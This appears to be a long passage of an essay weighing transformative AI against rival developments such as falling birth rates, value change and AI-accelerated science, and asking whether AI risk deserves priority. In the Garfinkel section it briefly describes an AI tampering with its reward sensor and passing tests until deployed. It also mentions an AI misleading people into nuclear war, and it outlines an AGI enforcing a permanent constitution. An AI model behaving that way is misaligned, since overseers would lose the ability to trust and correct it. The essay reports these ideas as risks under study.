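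When the population keeps shrinking, income levels off in both cases. The table applies Jones's formulas to an economy that starts with 1% growth. For the last column, Jones took β to be 2 or 3, based on studies of how quickly research gets harder.

| Yearly fall in population | Final income if ideas stay as easy to find | Final income if ideas get harder to find |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7.4 times today's, with half the rise in about 250 years | 1.9–2.5 times, with half the rise in 85–133 years |
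| 1% | 2.7 times, with half the rise in about 97 years | 1.6–1.9 times, with half the rise in about 50–75 years |

The population would eventually fall by about 1% a year if women averaged 1.6 children and generations were 30 years apart. Many rich countries are already near or below that birth rate. For comparison, income growth of 1% a year for 300 years would make people about 20 times richer. Jones calls the bad outcome an "Empty Planet", in which living standards stagnate while humanity slowly disappears. A society that waits too long to raise its birth rate can become trapped in this outcome, even if it then adopts the best available policies.

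Some groups still have large families, and even a small one could eventually reverse population decline. Ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel have averaged more than seven children per woman in recent decades. A group that doubled every 30 years and kept all its members would grow 128-fold in 210 years. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* mentions other ways to offset the decline, such as drawing on talented people in China and India, and women everywhere, who never had the chance to do research. AIs that do research could break the link between population and ideas altogether.

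Falling birth rates could matter enormously over centuries, but they can't by 2036, because the population will still be growing then. Even in the worst case, people would be richer than they are now for a very long time.

### Would a change in values show up on a chart?

Political change produced one of the six sharp upward curves in Muehlhauser's measures. The share of people living in democracies rose from 0.69% in 1800 to roughly half by 2000, though industrialisation may have helped to cause this. His finding that even the deadliest wars and rebellions left no lasting mark on his measures therefore doesn't seem to rule out political change as a rival to AI.

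None of his measures tracks slavery directly. Iceland was the first state to abolish slavery, in 1117, and Mauritania was the last, in 1981. About 10% of people in England were slaves before the Norman Conquest of 1066, and slavery disappeared quickly afterward. But many of those slaves became serfs, who were not free to leave their lord's land. Slavery may also have grown in the Islamic world. So whether freedom increased in the Middle Ages depends partly on whether serfs count as free, which better records alone can't settle.

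The charts also leave out animals. People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food every year, so if animals' suffering matters morally, a change in how people treat them could be as important as almost anything in human history. Such a change might barely move any of the six lines. Muehlhauser's results are therefore mainly evidence that wars and changes of ruler would not match AI.

### Social change has no roadmap

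Social science is harder to assess because its methods are not becoming steadily more powerful, and so far its effects tend to shrink outside the laboratory. In 2022, Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared trials of "nudges", small changes such as clearer letters or reminders. Nudges raised the share of people who did what the researchers wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points in academic papers, but by only 1.4 points in trials by two large American nudge units. A science that could reliably change how people think and live would need a breakthrough that nobody can now describe. Its outcomes could also vary widely, since a dictator could use it as easily as a teacher.

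It is unclear when a shift in power or values counts as having arrived. AI counts as transformative once it has the necessary abilities, but that standard would date the abolition of slavery to prehistory, because people have always been able to free their slaves. Abolition could instead be dated to the 1780s, when the movement began and nobody could know whether it would succeed, or to 1981, when the last country changed its law.

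Forecasters also can't list the steps a movement has yet to take. Brown points out that the campaign against slavery had no real precedent and was largely unimaginable before it began, so nobody in 1750 could have listed its steps in advance. Any particular movement has only a tiny chance of remaking the world by 2036. It may be much more likely that some movement now under way will eventually do so, but no one can tell which.

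These rough scores use the same definitions as those for energy and manufacturing, and again leave out any help from AI.

| Development | Likelihood | Timing | Size | Spread of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful social science | Well below 1% | Unknown | Possibly large enough | Wide |
| Shift in power between states | About 1%, though smaller shifts are nearly certain | Years to decades | Usually too small | Moderate, apart from the risk of war |
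| Change in values | No meaningful estimate | Decades to centuries | Possibly as large as AI's | Wide |
| Lasting world totalitarian rule | Below 0.1% | Probably centuries | Large enough | About as wide as AI's if world government could also turn out well |
| Falling birth rates | Close to zero, though the decline itself is nearly certain to continue | After mid-century | Large over centuries | Moderate, mostly bad |

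A change in values is the hardest of these to dismiss. Nuclear fusion and brain emulation fall short of AI because the engineering work they still need will probably take more than ten years. Nobody can identify similar work that would delay a moral movement. It fails the comparison only because nobody can show that it is likely, which is much weaker evidence against it than a reason to think it unlikely.

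## If AI speeds up the others, are they still rivals?

Most of AI's rivals, unlike a moral movement, depend on unfinished research, and AI may soon do much of it. If AI designs a drug that slows ageing, people could credit the drug, AI or both with transforming the world. The odds of 2% or less for slower ageing, nanofactories and brain emulation exclude any help from AI, so we can't use them to decide whether these technologies are separate from it.

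### Who gets the credit?

Under Karnofsky's detailed definition, AI shares the credit for a technology that transforms the world if AI could have done all the scientists' work on it. In that case, both the technology and AI have succeeded.

Taken literally, this has the odd result that AI can count as transformative while contributing nothing. Suppose a human team builds the first nanofactory in 2035 with no help from AI, and the nanofactory transforms the world. AI would still qualify if AI systems elsewhere could have done the whole job.

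Whether a rival development depends on AI can be an empirical question. Someone who gives a drug against ageing a 5% chance without AI and a 40% chance with it is making two forecasts, and either could be wrong. Researchers could test such claims by comparing laboratories that use AI heavily with similar ones that don't.

If every technology developed with AI's help counts as a success for AI, then the other developments depend on AI by definition. Scientists already use AI so widely that, under this rule, almost every invention of the 2030s would count as AI's, and nothing could show that AI had a rival. Sequencing the human genome required computers, but most people call it an achievement of biology rather than computing. Karnofsky's definition is stricter because it excludes AI that does only part of the scientists' work.

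Catastrophes raise the same problem. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest, estimates that if developers build AGI by 2070, the chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of it is 5.7%. Other routes, including nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that AI makes worse, add 6.0%. Counting those wars and pandemics as AI disasters therefore roughly doubles the risk attributed to AI. Some cases fit both categories, such as an AI system with its own goals that misleads people into starting a nuclear war. The essay assigns these to loss of control to keep the categories separate. Its inputs are mostly guesses, but any estimate of AI risk has to choose how to classify such catastrophes.

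### A worked example

Some invented numbers make the dependence easier to see. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of becoming transformative within the time window. A rival has a 40% chance of arriving if AI does, and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The rival's total chance is then

0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.20 + 0.025 = 22.5%

| | AI arrives | AI does not arrive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival arrives | 20% | 2.5% | 22.5% |
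| Rival does not arrive | 30% | 47.5% | 77.5% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

About nine tenths of the rival's total (20 of the 22.5 points) comes from worlds with transformative AI, though AI may not be responsible for all of that. If the rival would have had a 5% chance in those worlds even without AI, 2.5 of the 20 points aren't due to AI. The remaining 17.5 points are 78% of the total.

Someone could defend putting the rival's likelihood at 5% (its chance without AI), 22.5% (its overall chance) or 40% (its chance once AI has arrived). The overall figure is less than half of AI's, because a rival that needs AI's help can arrive only if AI does, and even then might not. To reach 50% overall, this rival would need a 95% chance of arriving once AI has.

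AI's total may also depend on the rival. Suppose 10 of AI's 50 percentage points come from cases where it transforms the world only by inventing the rival technology. Those 10 points then appear in both totals, and removing them from both leaves AI with 40% and the rival with 12.5%. Adding up the stakes of the two developments without allowing for this overlap counts the same event twice.

### A century of progress in a decade

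AI might speed up many technologies at once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argued that this could compress a century of technological progress into ten years. It estimated that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the amount of thinking that AI systems can do was growing at least 25-fold a year. Better software and training let the same chips run about ten times as many systems of a given ability each year, and the supply of chips for running them grew about 2.5-fold. AI's faster growth makes little difference while AI does only a small part of the world's research. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers, total research effort will grow almost as fast as AI's contribution.

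Progress doesn't rise in proportion to effort, so they used the same kind of formula that Jones applied to shrinking populations, with research effort in place of the number of people. They set λ at ¾, which means that 100 times as many researchers would progress only about 32 times as fast (100^0.75), because researchers often duplicate each other's work. They set β at 2.4, so ideas get harder to find as technology advances. With these values, making a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow at least 600-fold over that decade.

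To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raised the requirement to about 10,000-fold. Their conservative scenario assumes that training runs stop growing and that AI doesn't set off an accelerating loop of better software. Even then, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or nearly ten-million-fold in a decade. They concluded that a century of progress in a decade was likely unless people agreed to slow AI down.

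Their decade starts when AI matches human research effort, which they thought likely within 20 years and possible much sooner. If that happened at the end of 2031, only the first half of the decade would fall inside Karnofsky's window.

Several dangerous technologies might also arrive close together. MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples include engineered pathogens, swarms of tiny armed drones, much larger nuclear arsenals and atomically precise manufacturing. To show how little time governments would have, they imagined the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project would have begun in October 1926, and the bombing of Hiroshima would have followed three months later. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Faster research would produce better defences, such as ways to detect new diseases, but MacAskill and Moorhouse still expected the yearly risk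 of a global catastrophe to rise for many years.

If they are right, the best and worst outcomes of several rivals are also possible outcomes of AI. A world that got nanofactories from AI would face the dangers of both.

### Experiments, factories and rules

Greater intelligence can't shorten a clinical trial that has to follow patients for a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse accepted this but gave reasons to expect rapid progress anyway. AI could learn more from existing data, replace some experiments with simulations, and design the remaining ones far better. They also pointed out that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine made none.

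The point about averages supports their forecast, but it gives little reason to expect any particular rival to AI to arrive sooner. A century of progress in mathematics wouldn't by itself slow ageing or build a nanofactory. Each rival can advance only as fast as its slowest step, and for genetic enhancement that step is waiting for children to grow up.

In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse tried a more pessimistic model, credited to the economist Phil Trammell. In this model, AI researchers quickly finish the work they can do in parallel, then must wait for experiments that have to happen one after another. Ten million times as much research effort makes technology advance only about 13 times as fast, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They admitted that under these assumptions the case for a century of technological progress in a decade "no longer seems clear". So the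 number of AI researchers may matter less than how much research must happen in sequence, which nobody has measured well.

A new power station or high-tech factory also takes time to build, usually one to three years not counting permits, though Tesla finished its Shanghai car plant in ten months. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example in which fully automated factories could double their number in two years at full capacity, but use only three quarters of that capacity to do so, and therefore double about every two and a half years. Industry would quadruple in five years, which is astonishingly fast but still far slower than Drexler's nanofactories, which are meant to double in hours.

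Regulators can also take time, even in an emergency. In 2020, the American drug regulator held its public meeting on the Pfizer Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the regulator has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. AI could prepare the paperwork in minutes, but only a change in the rules would shorten the notice period.

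### Mathematics and medicine

AI has sped up mathematics more clearly than any laboratory science. The OpenAI model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem needed no laboratory, and mathematicians can check a proof without building anything or waiting for patients' results.

Drug development is very different. Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within about two to four years of diagnosis. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose which protein to target and to design the drug molecule. It had a candidate drug after 18 months and finished the first human tests within 30 months, according to AJMC's *AI Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received the drug in a Phase 3 trial, usually the last stage of testing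 before a company applies for approval.

Insilico Medicine's Phase III trial of an AI-developed drug will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks each, and the company doesn't expect to enrol the last of them until November 2028. It hopes for approval in September 2030 (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). Alex Zhavoronkov, the chief executive, said AI greatly speeds up finding a candidate drug, but "after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic".

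Insilico identified the protein at the end of 2019, so the whole process will take nearly 11 years if all goes well. Finding the drug took 18 months, about a seventh of that. If this stage would have taken four and a half years without AI, then AI saved three years and made the whole process about 1.3 times as fast. Finding the drug instantly would have saved only another 18 months.

The example is directly relevant to one of AI's rivals, because Zhavoronkov's long-term goal is to treat ageing. He sees lung disease as a step towards that goal because he suspects that the same protein plays a part in ageing, but he says it will take several more experiments to prove this. If an AI discovered a drug against ageing tomorrow, there would be a similar wait, and probably a longer one.

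### What scientists report

Surveys suggest that AI helps most scientists moderately. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of the researchers surveyed used AI every day. The researchers reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week, and they spent most of that time on more research. For someone who works 50 hours a week, that would make the same work go about 1.16 times as fast (50/43), which is a real benefit but far less than the tenfold speedup needed to fit a century of progress into a decade.

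*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that nearly half of the 637 researchers, based in Britain and the United States, also said they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Ideas were coming faster than laboratories could test them. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, likewise reports that AI was less helpful in the laboratory.

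*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's use. In an accompanying survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. They had all signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they were probably keener on AI than most scientists. Many of the people behind these two studies work for Google or OpenAI, which sell AI. Hours saved are also hard to judge from memory.

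A randomised trial gives better evidence about practical laboratory skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a series of biology tasks. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best AI models of the time. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be chance.

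AI may still have helped. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and generally got further before giving up. The best combined estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from about a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely. Too few people finished for the trial to detect a moderate benefit. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it. The trial doesn't show how much AI helps a good laboratory now, because AI models have improved enormously since the summer of 2025 and experienced scientists may get more out of them than beginners do.

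### How the rivals could affect AI

The other developments could also affect AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 30% chance that war would derail AGI before 2043. Most of the world's most advanced chips come from Taiwan, so a war there could set AI back by years. War might also speed AI up, if governments spent heavily on it as they did on nuclear physics in the 1940s.

An unlikely rival can't change AI's odds much. Suppose a major war has a 10% chance and would cut AI's chance from 50% to 25%. AI's overall chance then falls only to 47.5%. In the earlier example, by contrast, AI raised its rival's chance from 5% to 22.5%.

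AI could also make war more likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse worried that a country about to fall permanently behind might attack while it still had a chance of winning. If that war then delayed AI, counting it only as a rival to AI would leave out AI's role in starting it.

Enhanced people might make AI safer by finding reliable ways to control it, or more dangerous by building it sooner. But scientists enhanced before birth couldn't start work until the 2050s at the earliest, so they would matter to AI only if its progress slowed a great deal. TsviBT (2026), in *To what extents will currently-shaped AI speed up biology research?*, considers what would happen if regulation or technical limits kept AI from improving much. TsviBT asks which biological research tasks such AI might speed up tenfold or a hundredfold, and which it would speed up only slightly, such as designing new kinds of experiments.

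Human enhancement, a main topic of the post, would have its best claim to be a real rival if biologists used AI of roughly today's kind to create much cleverer people. AI would have helped without being able to do all the scientists' work, so under Karnofsky's clause about other technologies, the transformation would count for biology alone.

### Which kind of AI would come first?

AI could also transform the world before it can do everything scientists do. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes three paths. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI changes little until a breakthrough suddenly produces superintelligent systems. In a "turbocharged economy", AI first speeds up many industries and sciences, while people learn by trial and error how to manage it. On an "epistemics first" path, AI changes how people find information, make decisions and cooperate,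 long before it can act independently on a large scale.

How separate the rival developments are from AI depends on how AI develops. If superintelligence arrives suddenly, the rival technologies will still be roughly where they are now. In a turbocharged economy, some of them could arrive with AI's help while people still do much of the research. If AI first improves how people reason and cooperate, the result might look more like political or cultural change than a new machine. Forethought compares the possible effects to those of literacy or liberal democracy.

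Forethought expected AI to cause major changes before superintelligence, because technologies rarely improve in large jumps and existing systems already seemed nearly able to cause such changes. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. AI companies have automated their own research quickly while the rest of the economy has changed little, which looks more like the silent path. But scientists' daily use of AI suggests a broader change may have begun.

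The order of arrival isn't necessarily fixed. People could speed up tools for cooperation or safety research so that these exist before the most dangerous systems do. Forethought considered the silent path unusually dangerous and thought this approach might avoid it.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

A useful baseline for "without AI" is a world where AI stays at about its present level, rather than one with no AI, because laboratories already use it every day. A forecaster can then estimate how likely each rival is in that world, and how much more likely transformative AI would make it.

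A fair comparison between AI and another development has to use the same rule for crediting advances to each, just as it has to use the same rule for dating their arrival. Karnofsky's odds for a superb cancer drug left out cases where AI was the main cause, while his odds for AI included technologies that AI might develop. If the same approach were applied to biology as a whole, complete mastery of the human body achieved by AI would raise AI's odds but not biology's. Such cases should count for both or for neither. If they count for neither, AI has to qualify in another way, such as by doing most human jobs.

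Counting developments that AI speeds up for both AI and its rivals raises the rivals' chances, though probably not to the level of AI's. The expert panel's forecasts imply about a 27% chance of an AI transformation by the end of 2036. Suppose slower ageing has a 2% chance without an AI transformation and, very generously, a 20% chance with one. Its overall chance is then about 7% (0.27 × 0.20 + 0.73 × 0.02), more than three times its chance without AI but only about a quarter of AI's. A longer window would help slower ageing more, because trials would have time to finish.

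For nuclear war and natural pandemics, the rule for giving credit matters much less. Either could begin tomorrow without any help from AI.

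## Would passing the test make AI risk the top priority?

Even if AI stands out from every rival on all four conditions, people might do more good by working on something else, because they may be unable to change how AI turns out. Arguments for working on AI often begin with its size. For example, *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026) starts with hunter-gatherers 15,000 years ago who couldn't have imagined cities or aeroplanes. But size alone isn't enough, and 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* adds the separate premise that work on the problem is "neglected and tractable".

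### The Englishman of 1780

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on the long-run effects of AI, made the best-known objection in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), a talk at a conference for effective altruists, people who look for the most effective ways to do good. He accepted that effects on future generations matter most, that technology will change the world enormously, and that AI will probably be among the most transformative technologies. But he denied that these premises show we ought to work on AI.

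Garfinkel's examples were electricity, the steam engine, the wheel and steel. All of them changed the world, but it is hard to think of anything an individual could have done early in their development to produce a lasting and foreseeably good effect. An Englishman in 1780 who knew how important industry would become still wouldn't have known how to make it go well for people today. He concluded that what matters is leverage. The outcome has to be able to go either way, and people have to be able to foresee that it will stay good or bad far into the future.

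*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) uses steam and electricity to support the opposite side, arguing that AI may have long-term impacts because earlier general purpose technologies had large effects on society. Both points can be true, since a technology can greatly change society without giving anyone much control over the result.

Garfinkel later suggested in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), that an altruist during the Industrial Revolution could have tried to spread inventions faster or help a better country take the lead. But Britain's lead faded within about 200 years, and perhaps nobody could have changed which country industrialised first.

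These examples favour his conclusion, because none of the technologies could plausibly have ended civilisation soon after its invention. Nuclear weapons could have, and treaties probably did limit how many countries acquired them. The interview also covers genetic engineering, for which scientists agreed on safety rules in the 1970s, long before the technology was powerful. Some of those norms survive, though they don't cover some of today's riskiest experiments.

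*Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, a sympathetic reply, points out that Garfinkel's case counts against almost any attempt to influence the far future. If so, it gives little reason to prefer another cause with the same aim. It does weaken the case for AI work more than the case for preventing pandemics, because everyone agrees that fewer pandemics would be better, whereas people who want AI to "go well" have to decide what that means.

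### Adding leverage to the formula

Expected stakes leave out whether anyone can change the outcome. To estimate the value of acting, we add leverage to the formula:

value of acting = probability of arrival × value gap × leverage

Here leverage is how much the action raises the probability of the better outcome, if the development arrives. Suppose a funder can spend the same amount on AI or on a rival, with these invented figures:

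| | Probability of arrival | Value gap | Expected stakes | Leverage | Value of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 30% | 100 points | 30 | 0.1 percentage points | 0.03 |
| Rival | 5% | 60 points | 3 | 2 percentage points | 0.06 |

AI has ten times the expected stakes, but the funder would do twice as much good by spending the money on the rival. For a pandemic or a nuclear war, most of the useful work goes toward preventing the event, so the value of that work is how much it lowers the probability multiplied by the loss the event would cause.

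Leverage can also be negative. Karnofsky thought it would be easy to do harm while trying to reduce AI risk. Raising the alarm might lead to distorted press coverage and premature regulation, and turn AI researchers against the subject. If an action is equally likely to make things better or worse by the same amount, its expected value is zero, however high the stakes.

### Accidents and war

Garfinkel considered three ways in which early work on AI might have lasting effects: preventing accidents, preventing instability and influencing what gets locked in.

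An accident with an advanced AI system might do damage from which civilisation couldn't recover. Engineers could reduce this danger in advance if they knew what to work on. Karnofsky long assumed they didn't, because AI methods would change too much before the danger arose. He changed his mind partly because he came to think advanced AI might arrive within 20 years, and partly because researchers described problems that seemed worth solving whenever it arrived. For example, a system that learns by maximising a reward signal might learn to tamper with the sensor that produces the signal, so that it always reports the maximum reward. The system could pass every test and do this only once it was capable enough and had access to the outside world.

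In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, partly to make AI safer. Developers later used the method to turn language models into chatbots. This example shows that a small group can shape a technology years in advance. It is weaker evidence that the group can foresee the results, because the method also made AI far more useful and so probably sped up the race to build it.

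Garfinkel thought the published arguments about catastrophic accidents were weak. Many relied on thought experiments, such as a superintelligent system that turns the world's resources into paperclips because a factory owner told it to make as many as possible. They also tended to depend on one system suddenly becoming far more capable than all others. If progress is gradual, smaller failures should give people warning. By 2020, his estimate of the chance of an existential accident was roughly a tenth of what it had been when he first found these arguments convincing.

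The argument from instability is that AI could make a great-power war more likely. For instance, underwater drones might become able to track nuclear submarines, and a country that could no longer count on striking back might be tempted to strike first. Garfinkel thought such risks were plausible and badly under-researched. But even a fairly large war might not affect the very long run, and someone who wants to prevent war could work on problems other than AI. Hypersonic missiles could be just as destabilising over the next couple of decades, and relations between the United States and China might matter more than either technology.

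### A constitution that enforces itself

Some decisions have lasting effects. The American constitution still shapes politics after more than two centuries, and the outcome of the Second World War still affects which countries are powerful. But Garfinkel doubted that lock-in gave people much leverage. Ancient Egypt was a great power for thousands of years, yet its culture has little influence now. Apart from the major religions, he found few examples of choices that lasted much longer than a few centuries. It is also hard to know what would be worth preserving in a world that has changed beyond recognition.

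Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in*, which Forethought dates to October 2022, that AI could make institutions last far longer. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay in MacAskill's series on better futures, restates their argument. Suppose one government or alliance dominates the world after the arrival of AGI and wants to preserve its constitution forever. It could take four steps:

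1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give that AGI the power to enforce it, for instance by making every military and police robot obey the constitution and preventing anyone from building robots that don't.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
4. Reload the original regularly to check that the working copies, which change as they learn, still have the same goal.

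Human institutions change partly because their founders die and their successors want different things. An AGI need not die or change its goals, so an institution that relied on one could keep consulting its founders' intentions, as if the US Supreme Court could still ask James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they had meant.

Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that such an agreement could continue even if both sides later regretted it. A country might also commit irrevocably to retaliating against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliating would harm its own people.

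A government might be able to secure permanent control in stages. If it was sure of keeping power for 10 years, it could use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those to secure the next 40. *Persistent Path-Dependence* calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If this is possible, the decisive moment could come long before anyone knows how to build a permanent regime.

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This figure is best read as his judgment of how much is still undecided, since he doesn't derive it from a model.

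This answers half of Garfinkel's objection well. It explains why the future might be much harder to change than the past was, but not how people working today could tell which choices will last, or how they could influence the governments that make them. The first step also requires engineers to give an AGI exactly the goal they intend, which is the problem people worried about accidents are trying to solve. If engineers fail, the same copies and checks might preserve a goal that nobody chose.

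MacAskill also disputes the common view that extinction is the one outcome whose effects would certainly last. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe. On these figures, the chance that nobody would replace us is about 25% (0.5 × 0.5). Anyone who expects the replacements to do as well as we would should therefore value preventing extinction about 75% less. This weakens the long-term case for preventing pandemics as well as AI disasters, although the deaths of everyone now alive would be just as terrible.

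### What has changed since Garfinkel's talk

Garfinkel did not think people should avoid working on AI. He knew of no cause that offered high assurance of improving the long-term future. Since AI safety and governance offered at least plausible ways to do so, he placed them "head and shoulders above most areas". He also considered them extraordinarily neglected, with probably fewer than a hundred people in the world working on them with very long-term effects in mind.

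That number is out of date. By 2025, about 1,100 people were working full time at organisations focused on AI safety, roughly 600 of them on technical research. The count leaves out many academics and includes some people whose work is only loosely related to safety. Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might still fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred.

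How much this matters depends on how quickly the best opportunities run out. In the simplest case that MacAskill and colleagues discuss, progress grows with the logarithm of the work done, so the progress from one more worker is inversely proportional to the number already working. If the field grew from 100 people to 1,100, each new person would add only one eleventh as much as before. Transformative AI looks more likely than it did in 2018, but probably not eleven times as likely. If every worker contributes equally, however, a new person adds as much as before, however large the field becomes. How quickly opportunities run out probably varies within the field. For example, only a few dozen people work specifically on the danger that AI will concentrate power, so newcomers there may still find easy and important things to do.

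Some of Garfinkel's other premises have also weakened. He said that many AI researchers, perhaps most, found catastrophic accidents implausible when they heard the idea in summary. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 38% of researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. He also objected that in the classic stories a system becomes capable first and receives its goal afterwards, whereas researchers usually trained a system towards a goal from the start. Developers now train a general language model first and shape its behaviour later, which is closer to the stories. But today's models follow subtle instructions well, as he expected, so misunderstanding what people want now looks like a smaller part of the problem.

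His doubt that anyone would make irreversible decisions about AI soon is harder to maintain now that forecasters take an AI transformation by 2036 seriously. But his main point doesn't depend on dates, because a transformation can be close and still be beyond anyone's power to steer.

### Who looked for the rivals?

Even the claim that AI stands out may partly reflect who made the comparison. Karnofsky knew more about AI than about the developments he compared it with, and he was explaining why his organisation planned to prioritise it. He recognised the risk of an "echo chamber", in which his technical advisers and other effective altruists reinforced his views. To reduce it, he and his colleagues asked to speak to 35 AI researchers they didn't know well, making a particular effort to include sceptics, and spoke to 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, but a few prominent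 researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk, and most of those they spoke to hadn't thought much about the risks. AI researchers also couldn't help him check his views on nanotechnology or ageing.

Garfinkel saw several social reasons why effective altruists might overrate AI. It is fun to discuss, is a surprising answer to what matters most, and had become part of the community's culture. Readers who noticed a gap in the argument often assumed that someone with more expertise had already filled it, perhaps in a document they hadn't seen. As more people accepted the conclusion, it looked better tested than it was.

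Garfinkel also warned of "justification drift", in which people stay interested in AI while their reasons change. This has happened to some extent, since early writers stressed a sudden leap by one system, while many people now worry more about a gradual loss of control or a small group seizing power. But changing one's reasons can also be a sign of learning. A better sign of bias is confidence that never falls when an argument fails. Garfinkel's own confidence did fall, because he lowered his estimate of the risk from accidents by more than he raised his concern about other ways AI could matter.

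Defenders of the comparison sometimes point out that nobody has named a convincing rival to AI. A commenter on *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel’s “How sure are we about this AI stuff?”* explained that a lack of good counterarguments is strong evidence for a claim when many people rely on it. People use 2 + 2 = 4 all the time, so someone would have noticed if it were false. When few people care about a claim, there may be good arguments against it that nobody has written down. Hardly anyone has tried to show that brain emulation or a change in values matches AI, so the lack of a strong case for either is weak evidence that AI has no rival.

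Nobody seems to have published a systematic search for rivals to transformative AI since 2016. Ord and the 2022 forecasting tournament compared several dangers, but not the possible benefits of each development. MacAskill and Moorhouse examined many technologies, but treated them as consequences of AI. A proper search would start by asking specialists in many fields to nominate developments before anyone mentioned AI.

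Such a search would still miss some. Mirror bacteria came to wide attention more than eight years after Karnofsky drew up his list. Someone making a similar list in 1935 could easily have dismissed nuclear weapons, yet physicists discovered fission in 1938 and the United States bombed Hiroshima less than seven years later. Ord rated the risk from unforeseen dangers of human origin as high as the risk from engineered pandemics. Nobody can work directly on a danger they can't name, but the possibility of such dangers is a reason to keep some money and attention free.

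Bias is probably a smaller problem in estimates of AI's likelihood and timing than it was in 2016, because people can now measure what AI systems do, and forecasters from outside the original circle also expect large effects. Estimates of the range of possible outcomes still depend mostly on argument, much of it from people who were already worried about AI.

### Does AI have to be unique?

AI would be no less dangerous if another development matched it. If engineered pandemics did, a year of good work on AI would still achieve just as much, and society would have the resources to work on both. Uniqueness matters more to a funder with a fixed budget. If progress on each problem grows with the logarithm of spending, and the two are equally important and equally easy to improve, the funder should divide its money equally between them.

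Garfinkel drew a similar distinction in the interview with Lempel and colleagues. He had no doubt that society was spending too little on AI safety and governance, but he was unsure how AI compared with the best alternatives, such as preparing for pandemics or preventing nuclear war. The 2017 film *The Boss Baby* had cost more to make and market than had ever been spent on AI safety and governance research aimed at the long term, and he thought the field deserved at least five times as much as the film. He would encourage a machine learning researcher to work on AI safety, but he wouldn't urge a biologist to give up work on pandemics for it, because people achieve more in fields that suit them.

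The case for reducing AI risk doesn't require special concern for the far future either. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning might justify focusing on the largest risks. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and that a $10 billion programme would remove one hundredth of that risk. With 8.3 billion people alive, the programme would save 830,000 lives on average, at about $12,000 each. US government agencies routinely approve safety rules that cost millions of dollars per life saved, so this would be an excellent use of public money.

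A donor who counts only people alive today might still do better elsewhere, because the most effective health charities can save a life for roughly $5,000. If the same programme removed a tenth of the risk instead of a hundredth, the cost would fall to about $1,200 per life and AI would be the better choice, even though the size of the danger would be the same.
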